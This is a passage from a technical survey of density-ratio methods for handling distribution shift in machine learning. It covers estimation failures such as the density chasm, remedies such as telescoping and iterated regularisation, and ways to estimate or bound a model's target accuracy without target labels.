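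They also developed a way to find inputs for which the relationship between inputs and labels has changed. It trains one model on source labels and another on target labels, weights both samples to approximate the distribution of inputs they share, and fits a small decision tree to the differences between the two models' predictions. For income in California and Puerto Rico, the tree identified college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Both places have such people, so a high density ratio would not have identified them.

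Newer models are also vulnerable. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested a prior-fitted network on nine datasets from WhyShift and a similar collection, TableShift. Both the network and XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, were less accurate under label-link changes than under covariate shift. XGBoost was more accurate than the network under both kinds of shift, but by a smaller margin under covariate shift. The two kinds of shift came from different datasets, so some of the difference between them may reflect how hard the datasets were to begin with.

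All these comparisons need inputs that the source and target share. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that without shared inputs, the usual definition of a change in the link between inputs and labels can't be applied, because the source has no label probability to compare with the target's. They pair source inputs with target inputs so that the total distance between paired inputs is small, then measure how much the labels differ within pairs. The target error can exceed the source error by at most a multiple of the distance between paired inputs plus a multiple of the difference between their labels.

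Chen and Xia applied this to data from a competition to predict enzyme stability, with 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families. Thousands of competitors had struggled to make predictions for families missing from the training data. Chen and Xia trained a network on 60 families and treated each of the other 120 as a separate target. The estimated limit on the error followed the actual error closely, and they concluded that large label-link changes between families caused the failure.

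However, their measure also counts differences that are not label-link changes as defined here. Suppose the label always equals the input, every source input is 0 and every target input is 2. The rule is the same in both distributions, but the partners' labels differ by 2, so the measure counts a label-link change. Some of the change between enzyme families could be of this kind. Random labels also inflate the estimate. If the labels are coin flips in both distributions, partners will have different labels half the time. Chen and Xia prove that the irreducible error limits this inflation.

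### Testing the covariate-shift assumption

Testing premise 2 requires labelled examples from both distributions. Under covariate shift, the joint density of inputs and labels in the target is w(x) times the joint density in the source. *Density Ratio Permutation Tests* (Bordino and Berrett, 2025) bases a test on this relation. An ordinary permutation test pools two samples, repeatedly splits the pool at random, and checks whether the real split is unusual. This tests whether the two distributions are identical, so it would also reject when only the inputs had changed.

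Bordino and Berrett therefore favour divisions that put examples with high ratios in the target sample. When they divide one example from region A and one from region C so that each sample gets one, the example from region C goes to the target with probability 5 / (5 + 1/3), or about 94 percent. If the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged, the real division looks like a typical artificial one. If fewer people in region B have jobs in the target, the real target sample will tend to contain fewer employed people from region B than the artificial target samples do.

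If the ratio is known, the test keeps its false alarm rate at or below the chosen level at any sample size. Errors in an estimated ratio can raise that rate, so a rejection may mean that the ratio is wrong rather than that the link between inputs and labels has changed. This makes premise 2 hard to test without relying on premise 3.

A correct rejection still doesn't show that accuracy has fallen. If the share of people in region B with jobs rose from 90 to 99 percent, a large enough sample would reveal the change, but the model's predictions would have become more accurate. Anyone who plans to trust predictions with low ratios can check the accuracy of those predictions more directly by labelling a random sample of them. Of 100 target inputs from region B, the model would get about 60 right, with a standard error of 5 points, which is enough to rule out an accuracy of 90 percent.

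## When the estimated ratio is itself unreliable

Premise 3 requires unlabelled samples to be enough to estimate w(x) where it matters, but the highest ratios rest on the fewest source samples.

Suppose we have 50 source inputs from the three-region example, and enough target inputs to estimate the target shares accurately. Region C holds about 5 of the 50. If it holds 4, the estimated ratio is 0.5 / 0.08, or 6.25 instead of 5, and if it holds none, the ratio is unbounded. The count in C typically varies by about 2 in either direction, so the estimate typically falls between 3.6 and 8.3. Region A holds about 30 inputs, and typical variation in that count moves its ratio only between 0.30 and 0.38.

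A flagging rule would still work despite these errors, since even 3.6 is well above the ratios of A and B. The rule can fail when the estimator has to distinguish more kinds of input. Suppose the inputs fall into a hundred types, each making up 1 percent of both the source and the target, so that every true ratio is 1. A sample of 50 source inputs has a 60 percent chance of containing none of a given type. The estimator would therefore give an infinite ratio to about 60 of the hundred types, although the distribution hasn't shifted. Wide bumps in KLIEP prevent this by pooling neighbouring inputs, but they can also pool an unfamiliar input with the familiar ones around it.

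### Effective sample size and the second moment

The effective sample size, which shrinks as the ratios become more uneven, is 35 percent of the sample in the three-region example. For a set of source inputs, the formula is

(Σ w)² / Σ w².

For 1,000 source inputs, this is 1,000,000 / 2,867, or about 349. The hundred inputs from region C contribute 2,500 of the 2,867.

Corinna Cortes, Yishay Mansour and Mehryar Mohri showed in 2010 how the squared ratios limit the accuracy of a weighted error estimate. Let V be the second moment of the ratio, which is the average of w² over the source, and let M be the largest ratio. For one fixed model, m labelled source examples and a chosen failure probability δ, the target error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

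weighted source error + √(2V ln(1/δ) / m) + 2M ln(1/δ) / (3m).

In the example, V is 2.87 and M is 5. With 1,000 source examples and δ = 5 percent, the added terms are 13.1 and 1.0 points, so a weighted source error of 19 percent guarantees a target error of at most 33 percent. Without any shift, V and M would both be 1, and the added terms would total 7.9 points. Because the average ratio is 1, m / V is roughly the effective sample size, and the larger term is the same as it would be with 349 unweighted examples. The bound is a worst case and assumes the ratios are exact.

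The bound also holds only if the ratio has a maximum, which it often doesn't. Metelli, Russo and Restelli (2025) point out that the ratio is likely to be unbounded for continuous distributions and the weighted average may then have infinite variance. Both happen, for instance, if the source is a bell curve of width 1 and the target has the same centre but a width of 1.5. Cortes and her co-authors proved another bound that allows unbounded ratios as long as V is finite, but it shrinks only as m^(−3/8) instead of m^(−1/2).

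A large V doesn't directly harm a flagging rule, because the rule doesn't average anything. But V is large when the source has few samples where the target is dense, which is also when the ratios are hardest to estimate.

### The density chasm

Suppose that the source and the target are bell curves of width 1. The table shows what happens as their centres move apart.

| Distance between centres | Accuracy of the best domain classifier | Ratio at the target's centre | Source samples needed for an effective sample size of 100 |
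|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 1.6 | 270 |
| 2 | 84% | 7.4 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 93% | 90 | 810,000 |
| 4 | 98% | 3,000 | 890 million |
| 6 | 99.9% | 66 million | 4 × 10¹⁷ |

As the distance increases from 4 to 6, the classifier's accuracy rises by 2 points while the ratio at the target's centre grows 22,000-fold. A domain classifier can therefore be almost perfectly accurate while its odds are wrong by orders of magnitude. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*.

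The training loss does little to make the classifier's odds accurate. If the true ratio at a target input is a million and the classifier's odds imply a billion, the overestimate lowers the logistic loss on that input by only about a millionth, because it makes the classifier more confident in a correct answer. The loss could penalise the overestimate only on source inputs that resemble the target, and the sample probably contains none. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) illustrates the same effect with a one-parameter model, whose loss becomes flatter around its optimum as the two distributions move apart.

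Rhodes and colleagues found that estimates usually fail once the Kullback-Leibler divergence exceeds about 20 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The divergence is the average of log w(x) over the target, so at 20 nats a typical target input is about 500 million times as common in the target as in the source. A shift of 0.63 standard deviations in each of 100 independent measurements is enough to produce a divergence that large. Estimates can also fail at smaller divergences. In a one-dimensional example from Rhodes and colleagues, which compares a very narrow bell curve with a broad one, the divergence is only 13 nats, but the estimate from 10,000 samples was still far from the truth, even though the model had the right form and a single parameter. Choi and colleagues got noticeably inaccurate ratios in two dimensions at 9 nats.

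A chasm makes the ranking mostly useless for flagging. Suppose that every target X-ray in the earlier example carried the hospital's logo and no source X-ray did. The true ratio would be infinite for every target X-ray, so the rule would flag every prediction. A domain classifier could reach perfect accuracy from the logo alone, so it would probably learn little about the medical content. Its estimated ratios would correctly show that the target is far from the source, but not which target X-rays have unusual content.

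### A chain of intermediate distributions

Telescoping estimation, the remedy that Rhodes and colleagues propose, replaces one easy classification task with several harder ones. It inserts intermediate distributions p₁, …, p_k between the target and the source, and writes the ratio as a product:

w(x) = [t(x) / p₁(x)] × [p₁(x) / p₂(x)] × … × [p_k(x) / s(x)].

A separate domain classifier estimates each factor. To get samples from the intermediate distributions, the method pairs target inputs with source inputs at random and mixes each pair, with the source's share rising along the chain. For the bell curves with centres 6 apart, five intermediate curves can be placed so that neighbouring centres are 1 apart. Neighbouring curves then overlap so much that the best classifier separates them with only 69 percent accuracy, and both samples contain many inputs from the shared region. With the source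 centred at 0, the logarithms of the six factors are x − 5.5, x − 4.5 and so on down to x − 0.5. Their sum, 6x − 18, is the logarithm of the full ratio. The errors in the factors also multiply. An overestimate of 10 percent at every step would make the product 77 percent too high, but this is small compared with the errors from estimating the ratio directly between distributions that barely overlap.

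In the one-dimensional demonstration, the chain did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. In a harder test with up to 320 dimensions, single-ratio estimates of the average log ratio became severely inaccurate above 20 nats, while the chain stayed accurate up to 80. Rhodes and colleagues also used ratios to correct a simple Gaussian model of handwritten digits. The uncorrected model scored 2.01 bits per pixel, where lower is better. With one ratio, the corrected model scored 1.96 to 2.01, depending on how they estimated the ratio, and with the chain it scored 1.35 to 1.39.

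The chain can also fail, because each classifier trains only on two neighbouring samples, while the product is reliable only if all the classifiers are right at the same input. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch but saw no harm from it in their experiments. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports a failure when two narrow, well-separated bell curves were linked through three intermediate ones. Every classifier was accurate on its own training distribution, but not on samples from the two original curves, and the product was wrong there too.

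Srivastava and colleagues instead train one classifier to choose among the source, the target and one or more auxiliary distributions that overlap both. The logarithm of w(x) is the classifier's score for "target" minus its score for "source". In their example, a single wide auxiliary distribution was enough to cover the gap between source and target. They report that the method often did much better than earlier estimators in high dimensions.

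### Learned features and fewer dimensions

Choi and colleagues re-encode the data with an invertible network trained to map the pooled samples to a single bell-shaped distribution. Srivastava and colleagues object that an invertible mapping can't reduce the discrepancy between two distributions. That is true of the measures in the table above, because the divergence, V and the effective sample size depend only on the ratios, which the mapping leaves unchanged. The mapping can help only by making the ratio easier to learn, and Srivastava and colleagues found that it didn't work well on their problems.

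Choi and colleagues measured moderate gains. They used ratios to select generated images that resembled a target set of digits, and the new encoding yielded 6.7 percent more such images than the raw pixels. When the target had inverted colours, the gain was 16.4 percent. In another experiment, they weighted synthetic training examples for a classifier of handwritten characters. Its accuracy was 76.7 percent without weights, 76.5 percent with weights from the raw images and 78.4 percent with weights from the new encoding. With KLIEP, the encoding made no difference. On a blood-donation dataset, the error was about 23.5 percent with either kind of KLIEP weight and without weights.

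Discarding dimensions can increase the effective sample size, which an invertible mapping can't do. *Low-Dimensional Density Ratio Estimation for Covariate Shift Correction* (2019) looks for a short summary of the input that keeps what is relevant to the label, and computes the ratio on that summary. Suppose 20 independent measurements each shift by half a standard deviation, but only two affect the label. The effective sample size of 1,000 source inputs is about 7 if the ratio uses all 20 measurements, and about 607 if it uses only those two.

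This remedy also removes irrelevant differences such as the logo. But the choice of what is relevant has to come from source labels, and a measurement that hardly varies in the source will look irrelevant there even if it matters a lot in the target. A ratio that leaves out this measurement will make the affected inputs look similar to source inputs.

### Repeated fits and different losses

In the earlier example, the penalty in the least-squares method uLSIF shrank region D's ratio from 20 to 0.2. In *Overcoming Saturation in Density Ratio Estimation by Iterated Regularization*, Gruber, Holzleitner and colleagues (2024) repeat the fit several times, each time penalising the distance from the previous estimate instead of from zero. In the example, region C's estimate goes from 2.5 to 3.75 to 4.4 and is almost exactly 5 after ten rounds. Region D's estimate has reached only 1.9 by then, but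 is at least above region B's.

In their theory, the guaranteed rate at which the error of a single penalised fit falls with the number of samples N stops improving at N^(−2/3), however smooth the true ratio is. Repeating the fit removes this limit. In practice the gains were mostly small. On ten artificial datasets with 50 dimensions and known ratios, the average error of a kernel version of uLSIF fell from 11.205 to 11.198, and that of logistic regression stayed at 11.400. The average error of an estimator with an exponential loss fell from 18.8 to 12.9, but nearly all of this improvement came from one dataset, and the error rose on four of the ten.

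Gruber and colleagues also used the ratios to combine neural networks into an ensemble for an unlabelled target. Repetition raised the kernel method's average accuracy from 78.7 to 79.0 percent on product reviews and from 52.8 to 53.0 percent on images. On motion data from phones and watches, it rose from 73.7 to 77.9 percent, but logistic regression reached 77.2 percent without repetition.

Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, changes the loss instead. Least squares penalises a small error of a given size equally at every ratio, while KLIEP and logistic regression penalise it less at larger ratios. Zellinger works out which loss function produces any chosen pattern of penalties, and proposes one whose penalty grows exponentially with the ratio. This loss penalises an error at a ratio of 5 about 3,000 times as heavily as the same error at a ratio of 1.

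Across 484 tasks of choosing or combining models, the new loss was among the best methods in 56 percent of cases, compared with 23 percent for least squares. The differences in accuracy were small. For combining models, average accuracy was 78.9 percent against 78.1 on the product reviews, 72.2 against 71.7 on the motion data and 52.2 against 52.1 on the images. In a simulation with only ten samples, the new loss avoided the exploding estimates that least squares produced with a weak penalty, but its ratios were flatter. Zellinger describes this as a drawback of penalising errors at large ratios more heavily. Flatter ratios do not harm a flagging rule if they keep their order, but the 484 tasks tested the ratios only as weights.

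### Displacement fields

Liu (2026), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields*, estimates the ratio by asking how the source would have to move to become the target. A displacement field v gives each point a direction and a distance. In one dimension, the model for the ratio is

log w(x) = −[v(x) s′(x) / s(x) + v′(x)] + a constant.

The score of the source, s′(x) / s(x), is the slope of its log density. For a source bell curve of width 1 centred at 0, the score is −x. If the target is the same curve moved 2 to the right, the field v is 2 everywhere, and the formula correctly gives log w(x) = 2x plus a constant. The fit is a convex problem and needs samples only from the target.

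Liu tested the method on networks that infer a simulator's parameters from its output, after the prior distribution of those parameters had changed. The score is how often a classifier could tell the network's samples from correct ones, so 50 percent is ideal. In one test, the uncorrected network scored 72.4 percent, the displacement method 52.3, and full retraining 51.1. Resampling with ratios from an ordinary domain classifier made the samples worse, raising the score to 81.6. When the new distribution had two peaks, the displacement method scored 57.3 percent, compared with 51.0 for retraining. Liu notes that moving probability between separate peaks may require a complicated field, and that very flexible fields can be numerically unstable in high dimensions.

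The method suits cases where the source is a generative model with a computable score. For photographs or patient records, someone would first have to estimate the score from samples, which raises the same problem of having few source samples where the target is dense.

### Checks that need no target labels

A natural first check is how well a domain classifier separates held-out source inputs from held-out target inputs. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* does this for patients from two hospitals and uses the cross-validated AUC to measure covariate shift. In the three-region example, the best possible classifier has an AUC of 0.76. An AUC near 1 suggests that the source and target barely overlap. An AUC near 0.5 doesn't show that they match, because the classifier may be too weak to find the difference, or the difference may be confined to a small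 region. If the distributions differ only in that region D makes up 0.1 percent of the source and 2 percent of the target, even the best possible classifier has an AUC of 0.51, although D's density ratio is 20.

Extreme values among the estimated ratios lower the effective sample size. If an estimator gave one of region C's hundred inputs a ratio of 500 instead of 5, the effective sample size would drop from 349 to 9. This check can't detect ratios that are too flat, because a constant ratio gives the full 1,000. The untuned KLIEP ratios that Enabe and Provasi computed would have passed it, with an effective sample size equal to 97 percent of the actual sample size.

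The true ratio averages 1 over the source, so the estimated ratios should average about 1 over source inputs held out from the fit. With 1,000 held-out inputs in the three-region example, the standard error of that average is 0.04. The average can be close to 1 even when individual estimates are wrong, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel. The check is also unreliable when overlap is poor. For two bell curves with centres 4 standard deviations apart, 84 percent of the average comes from inputs more than 3 standard deviations above the source's centre. A sample of 1,000 contains only one or two of those, so even the exact ratio would usually average well below 1.

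Users can compare different estimators by KLIEP's cross-validation score, the average of log ŵ(x) over held-out target inputs, after rescaling each estimator's ratios to average 1 over held-out source inputs. In the three-region example, the true ratios score 0.585 and a constant ratio scores 0. The score depends mostly on inputs that are common in the target distribution, so estimating region D's ratio as 1 instead of 20 would lower it by only about 0.04, which a user could easily mistake for noise.

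Flagging depends on the order of the ratios, so another useful check is to refit the estimator on random halves of both samples and compare which target inputs each fit would flag. If the lists differ a lot, the ranking is mostly noise. Even if the lists agree, the fits may share a mistake, such as bumps that are too wide or a penalty that hides region D.

Low ratios need a separate check, because KLIEP gives a very low ratio to an input far from every bump, which makes the input look extremely familiar. Measuring the distance to the nearest source input catches this error, since an input with a low ratio should have source inputs nearby. But distances depend on how the inputs are encoded. In raw pixels, a dark photograph of a new kind of object may be close to many dark photographs in the source.

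## Estimating average target accuracy from density ratios

Someone who can't tell which of a model's predictions are wrong may still want to estimate its average accuracy on the target distribution. This is easier because an overestimate for one input can cancel an underestimate for another.

### The weighted estimate

Take m labelled source examples from outside the training set, estimate the ratio at each one, and compute

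estimated target accuracy = (1/m) Σ w(x) × [1 if the prediction is right, 0 if it is wrong].

This estimate applies the weighting identity to a sample. It requires the relationship between inputs and labels to stay the same, the source and target distributions to overlap, and the ratios to be accurate in size, not just in order, but it doesn't require premise 1 or premise 4. If the accuracies of regions A and C were swapped, the estimate would correctly rise to 88.5 percent.

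Even with exact ratios, the estimate has sampling error. A sample of 1,000 source examples contains 100 from region C on average. If it contains 110, and 590 from region A instead of 600, the estimate rises from 81 to 84.2 percent, even though the model is least accurate in region C. The estimate rises because the ratios in the sample average 1.047 instead of 1. Dividing by the sum of the ratios instead of by m gives 80.4 percent. Over many samples, dividing by the sum lowers the standard error from 3.8 points to 2.4. Labelling 1,000 target inputs would give a standard error of 1.2 points.

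In *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026) tested the weighted estimate in a setting where the relationship between inputs and labels can't change. Their target was a pool of 1,620 recordings of places such as parks and trains, and their source was a subset of that pool, chosen for labelling by one of five rules. They estimated ratios on the classifier's internal features in three ways, using kernel densities, nearest neighbours and logistic regression.

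One rule repeatedly picks the recording farthest from those already chosen. With this rule, the unweighted accuracy was too low, and logistic regression corrected it best when there were 300 labels or fewer. Another rule picks the central recording of each cluster. With that rule, logistic regression overestimated the accuracy, while the other two methods stayed close to it. No method helped when a third rule picked the recordings on which the classifier was least confident. A small sample chosen this way contains no confident predictions, so no weights can make it represent them.

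### Weighting by slices

If every target X-ray has the logo and no source X-ray does, the true density ratio is zero at every source example, so the weighted estimate of accuracy is also zero. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by letting the user choose which differences between source and target to account for. The user writes "slicing functions", which are yes-or-no tests of an input, such as whether a photograph is blurry or a sentence contains "not". The method then computes density ratios using only the results of these tests.

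Chen and colleagues divide the properties of an input into four groups. The first group shifts, affects the model's performance and is known to the user. The second also shifts and affects performance but is hidden from the user. The third shifts without affecting performance, like the logo, and the fourth doesn't shift. Weighting by the first two groups gives the right average. The slices cover only the first group, so the hidden properties bias the estimate.

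Mandoline fits the ratios with the log-linear variant of KLIEP, using the slices and pairs of related slices as features. The user can also specify each slicing function's error rate, and the method corrects for it. Mandoline uses half of the labelled source examples to fit the ratios and the other half to estimate accuracy.

The simplest experiment used a classifier that labels faces as male or female, with blur as the only slice. Blurry photographs made up 1 percent of the source and 30 percent of the target, so the density ratio is 30 for blurry photographs and about 0.7 for sharp ones. The classifier was right on 91 percent of the blurry photographs and 97.5 percent of the sharp ones. Weighting these accuracies by the target shares gives 0.3 × 91 + 0.7 × 97.5 = 95.6 percent, which was the true target accuracy.

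The table gives the average error of each estimate in percentage points. The second task is to detect toxic comments when the target comments mention identity groups in different proportions than the source comments do. The last two columns are for classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, with SNLI as the source and MNLI, a more varied collection, as the target.

| Weights | Faces | Toxic comments | Sentence pairs, three labels | Sentence pairs, two labels |
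|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.74 | 1.62 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Domain classifier | 0.53 | 0.03 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Kernel mean matching | 1.76 | 1.25 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| uLSIF | 1.76 | 0.39 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Mandoline | 0.16 | 0.12 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

Mandoline was the most accurate except on toxic comments, where an ordinary domain classifier was nearly perfect. The first two tasks favour Mandoline because Chen and colleagues created the shifts by changing the proportions of the same slices they gave the method. However, replacing the identity labels with simple keyword searches made no important difference. The sentence pairs are a harder test because nobody knows all the ways the two collections differ. With two labels, all three standard methods did worse than using no weights.

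Another experiment shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of slices. In SNLI, when the second sentence uses only words from the first, it is labeled as following from the first in all but 1.7 percent of pairs. In the HANS collection, all pairs have this overlap, and half have a different label. Chen and colleagues moved 1 percent of HANS into the source and used the rest as the target. With word overlap as the only slice, the estimate was wrong by 16.9 points, because the slice combines pairs where the second sentence follows with pairs where it doesn't, and their proportions had changed. Adding slices for negation, sentence structure and the model's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points. The estimate from a domain classifier alone was wrong by 1.2 points, and adding the classifier's output as another slice reduced Mandoline's error to 0.6 points.

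### A threshold on confidence

The slices for the SNLI-to-MNLI test used only the model's predicted label and its uncertainty. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) drops the density ratio altogether. Suppose a model makes 90 errors on 1,000 held-out source examples. The paper's method, Average Thresholded Confidence, sets a confidence threshold that exactly 90 of these examples fall below, say 0.6. If 190 of 1,000 target inputs have confidence below 0.6, the estimated target accuracy is 81 percent.

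The 90 source examples below the threshold may not be the same 90 that the model gets wrong. For example, the model might be wrong on 50 of them and right on 40, and make its other 40 errors above the threshold. The target estimate is correct if, in the target data, correct predictions below the threshold are again as common as wrong predictions above it. Across several image and text collections, Garg and colleagues found the method two to four times as accurate as earlier ones.

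No theorem guarantees that balance, and the same unlabelled data can fit different accuracies, as the two worlds for region B showed. Garg and colleagues point out that this can happen even if we assume the shift is either a label shift or a covariate shift. The disease in the earlier example affects 10 percent of source patients. If the model predicts the disease whenever a test is positive, and the test is positive for 90 percent of the sick and 10 percent of the healthy, the model's error is 10 percent. The share of tests that are positive rises from 18 percent in the source to 34 percent in the target.

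If this is a label shift, the disease now affects 30 percent of patients and the test works as before, so the error is still 10 percent. If it is a covariate shift, a positive test still means a 50 percent chance of disease, as in the source, and the error is 17.8 percent. The density-ratio estimate is 17.8 percent in both cases.

### Bounds from a second classifier

A cautious lower bound on accuracy may be more useful than a best guess when an overestimate could do harm. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get such a bound by training a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The disagreement discrepancy is the rate at which the two classifiers disagree on target inputs minus the rate at which they disagree on source inputs.

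The true labels also have a discrepancy with the model. Their rate of disagreement with it is its error, so this discrepancy is the target error minus the source error. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large, then

target error ≤ source error + the critic's discrepancy + an allowance for sampling.

Suppose the source error is 9 percent and the critic disagrees with the model on 2 percent of source inputs and 20 percent of target inputs. With 10,000 examples from each distribution and a 1 percent chance of failure, the allowance is 3.4 points. The target error is then at most 9 + 18 + 3.4 = 30.4 percent.

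The argument assumes that one labelling rule holds in both distributions and that the critic found has at least as large a discrepancy with the model as the true labelling rule does. Rosenfeld and Garg consider this reasonable because the true labels aren't chosen to make a particular model fail. But training finds the critic by maximising a smooth substitute for the discrepancy, and *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that a poor substitute can underestimate the largest discrepancy. The bound then looks tighter but may be false.

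*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) addresses the opposite problem, bounds that are too pessimistic. Where source and target overlap, the training objective rewards the critic both for agreeing with the model and for disagreeing with it. In their simulations, this made the critic disagree more than necessary. To correct this, they train a domain classifier and multiply each target input's reward for disagreement by c(x), the estimated probability that the input came from the target. With samples of equal size, c(x) is 0.25 in region A, 0.5 in region B and 0.83 in region C, so the reward for disagreeing is largest in region C.

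This discount also relies on the assumption that the model does no worse on the target than on the source where the two overlap. The earlier change in region B would violate that assumption.

Mishra and Liu compared the methods on ten image datasets and one text dataset. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, and how often the estimate was safe, meaning no higher than the true accuracy. Both bounds allow a 1 percent chance of failure, and their critics use only the model's final outputs. The last two columns are for models trained with domain-adversarial methods such as DANN.

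| Method | Gap in points, other training | Safe, other training | Gap in points, adversarial | Safe, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 6.6 | 29% | 8.3 | 20% |
| Disagreement bound | 15.3 | 99% | 8.8 | 75% |
| ODD | 11.9 | 93% | 7.4 | 73% |

The confidence threshold came closest on average for ordinary models but usually overestimated their accuracy. ODD was 3.4 points closer than the original bound, but it overestimated accuracy in about 7 percent of cases instead of 1 percent. Its overestimates for these models were small, averaging 2.9 points.

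For adversarially trained models, ODD's overestimates averaged 7.4 points. These models' features hide the differences between source and target, so the domain classifier finds a lot of overlap even where the model is failing. If the features merged regions A and C, for example, c(x) would be 0.5 everywhere, and training would push the critic less strongly to disagree in region C. The original bound also became much less reliable, probably because its critic uses the same features.

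### Separable hospitals

A simpler approach is to measure how well a domain classifier separates source from target, and to expect a larger loss when the two are easy to separate. *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings* reports both separability and loss for intensive-care patients in the United States. Tuwani and Beam trained models at each hospital to predict death (16 hospitals), eight clinical conditions (7 hospitals) and remaining length of stay (15 hospitals), then tested each model at the other hospitals.

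The domain classifiers had a mean AUC of 0.94, with a standard deviation of 0.046, so almost any two hospitals were easy to tell apart. Performance fell after transfer in 87 percent of the tests of predicting death and 98 percent of those of predicting clinical conditions, but in only 58 percent of those of predicting length of stay.

Tuwani and Beam conclude that covariate shift mostly lowers performance, but they don't report whether the hospital pairs that were easiest to separate also had the largest losses. Results on the three tasks suggest that separability is a poor guide to the size of a loss, since performance didn't fall at all in 42 percent of the length-of-stay tests. The losses could also come partly from differences between hospitals in how labels depend on the inputs.

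### Chatbot preferences

Shi and colleagues used density ratios to estimate how well a model would predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The comparisons came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two answers. Shi and colleagues trained the model on 3,590 comparisons from May 2023, labeled by a panel of six language models, and estimated its performance using 2,816 slightly earlier comparisons that had human votes. The target was 1,499 comparisons from the following month, and they kept its human votes hidden until the estimates were final.

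They computed separate ratios for the two labelled samples:

| Labelled sample | AUC of domain classifier | Largest ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 0.80 | 55 | 428 of 2,816 |
| Language-model labels | 0.63 | 7.4 | 2,357 of 3,590 |

The human votes were only a few weeks older than the target, but their effective sample size for a weighted average was about 15 percent of the number of votes.

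To depend less on the ratios, Shi and colleagues combined them with a second model that predicts the human vote. The method averages this model's predictions over the target, then uses the weighted source examples to correct the model's mistakes. The same idea works for error rates. Suppose someone guesses error rates of 5, 10 and 20 percent for the three regions. The first two are correct, but the true rate in region C is 30 percent, and C's ratio is also estimated as 4 instead of 5. Weighting alone gives a target error of 16 percent instead of the true 19, and the guessed rates alone give 14 percent. The combined method starts from 14 and adds the weighted correction for region C, 0.1 × 4 × 10 = 4 points, to reach 18 percent. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the two mistakes, so it disappears if either the ratios or the guesses are right.

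On the chatbot data, weighting alone gave an estimated AUC of 0.841 (95 percent interval 0.803 to 0.878), and the combined method gave 0.848 (0.814 to 0.881). The trained model's AUC on the hidden votes was 0.81. Shi and colleagues note that the combined estimate is for an ideal model that has learned everything it could from the language-model labels, so the trained one may fall short. Errors in the ratios or a change in people's preferences could also explain part of the gap. The test covered only about half of the later comparisons, because Shi and colleagues kept only those between chatbot families that also appeared in the earlier periods.

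Their estimates were more accurate on census data from California, where they created the shift by sampling different ages. The relationship between the inputs and the label therefore stayed the same, and no density ratio exceeded 5. The combined method estimated an AUC of 0.866 for predicting who earns over $50,000, and the trained model's actual AUC was 0.855. Without the corrections, the estimate was 0.707.

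### Choosing between adapted models

Accuracy estimates that are too high or too low can still be useful if they rank models correctly. Developers who adapt a classifier to an unlabelled target usually have to choose among many versions trained with different settings. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces Deep Embedded Validation for this purpose. The method computes a weighted source error for each version, using density ratios estimated on that version's own features. Because adaptation brings the source and target features closer together, the ratios vary less than they would on the original images.

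The method also corrects for samples in which the ratios don't average 1. It measures how strongly the weighted error varies with the ratios and subtracts the part explained by that relationship. In the earlier sample with 110 examples from region C, the correction lowers the estimated accuracy from 84.2 percent to 81.0 percent.

The table shows the target accuracy of the version each method selected. VisDA has computer-generated source images and real target photographs, and Office-31 has pictures of office objects from three sources.

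| Basis for choosing | VisDA | Office-31 |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 66.4% | 82.6% |
| Weighted error, ratios on general-purpose features | 54.7% | 83.7% |
| Deep Embedded Validation | 72.4% | 87.8% |
| True target accuracy | 72.6% | 88.2% |

On VisDA, weighting with unsuitable ratios was much worse than ignoring the shift, while Deep Embedded Validation did almost as well as using the target labels. Without the correction for the average ratio, Deep Embedded Validation reached 70.2 percent.

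These results are surprising given how badly ODD did with adversarial features. You et al. call their estimate unbiased, but that is true only if features relate to labels in the same way in source and target, and they did not for the satellite images after adversarial training. The good choices on these collections suggest that versions with this fault were rare or scored badly for other reasons.

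### One average, many placements of the errors

In the three-region example, the weighted estimate of 81 percent is exact. Region C contributes 15 of the 19 points of error, but neither this figure nor the ratio of 5 shows where in region C the errors are.

Suppose 70 percent of the photographs in region C are clear and 30 percent are foggy, in both the source and the target. The model might be right on 70 percent of each kind, or it might be right on every clear photograph and wrong on every foggy one. In both cases, the accuracy in region C is 70 percent, the density ratio is 5 for every photograph there, and the estimated accuracy for the whole target is 81 percent.

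Flagging all the foggy photographs would mark 15 percent of the target inputs. If the model fails on all of them, every flagged prediction would be wrong, but if its errors are spread evenly, 70 percent of the flagged predictions would be right. Density ratios can't distinguish these cases, but someone could check whether the 30 or so errors among the 100 labelled source examples from region C were all on foggy photographs.

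## Ranking individual predictions by how likely they are to be wrong

Knowing that a model is right 81 percent of the time on the target isn't enough to decide whether to act on a particular prediction. Under premise 4, accuracy must differ enough between groups with high and low density ratios to rank individual predictions by how likely they are to be wrong.

Selective prediction uses such a ranking. The model makes a prediction only when an input's score meets a threshold, and the remaining inputs might go to a person. The score could be the density ratio, the model's confidence or anything else that ranks the inputs.

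### Measuring a ranking

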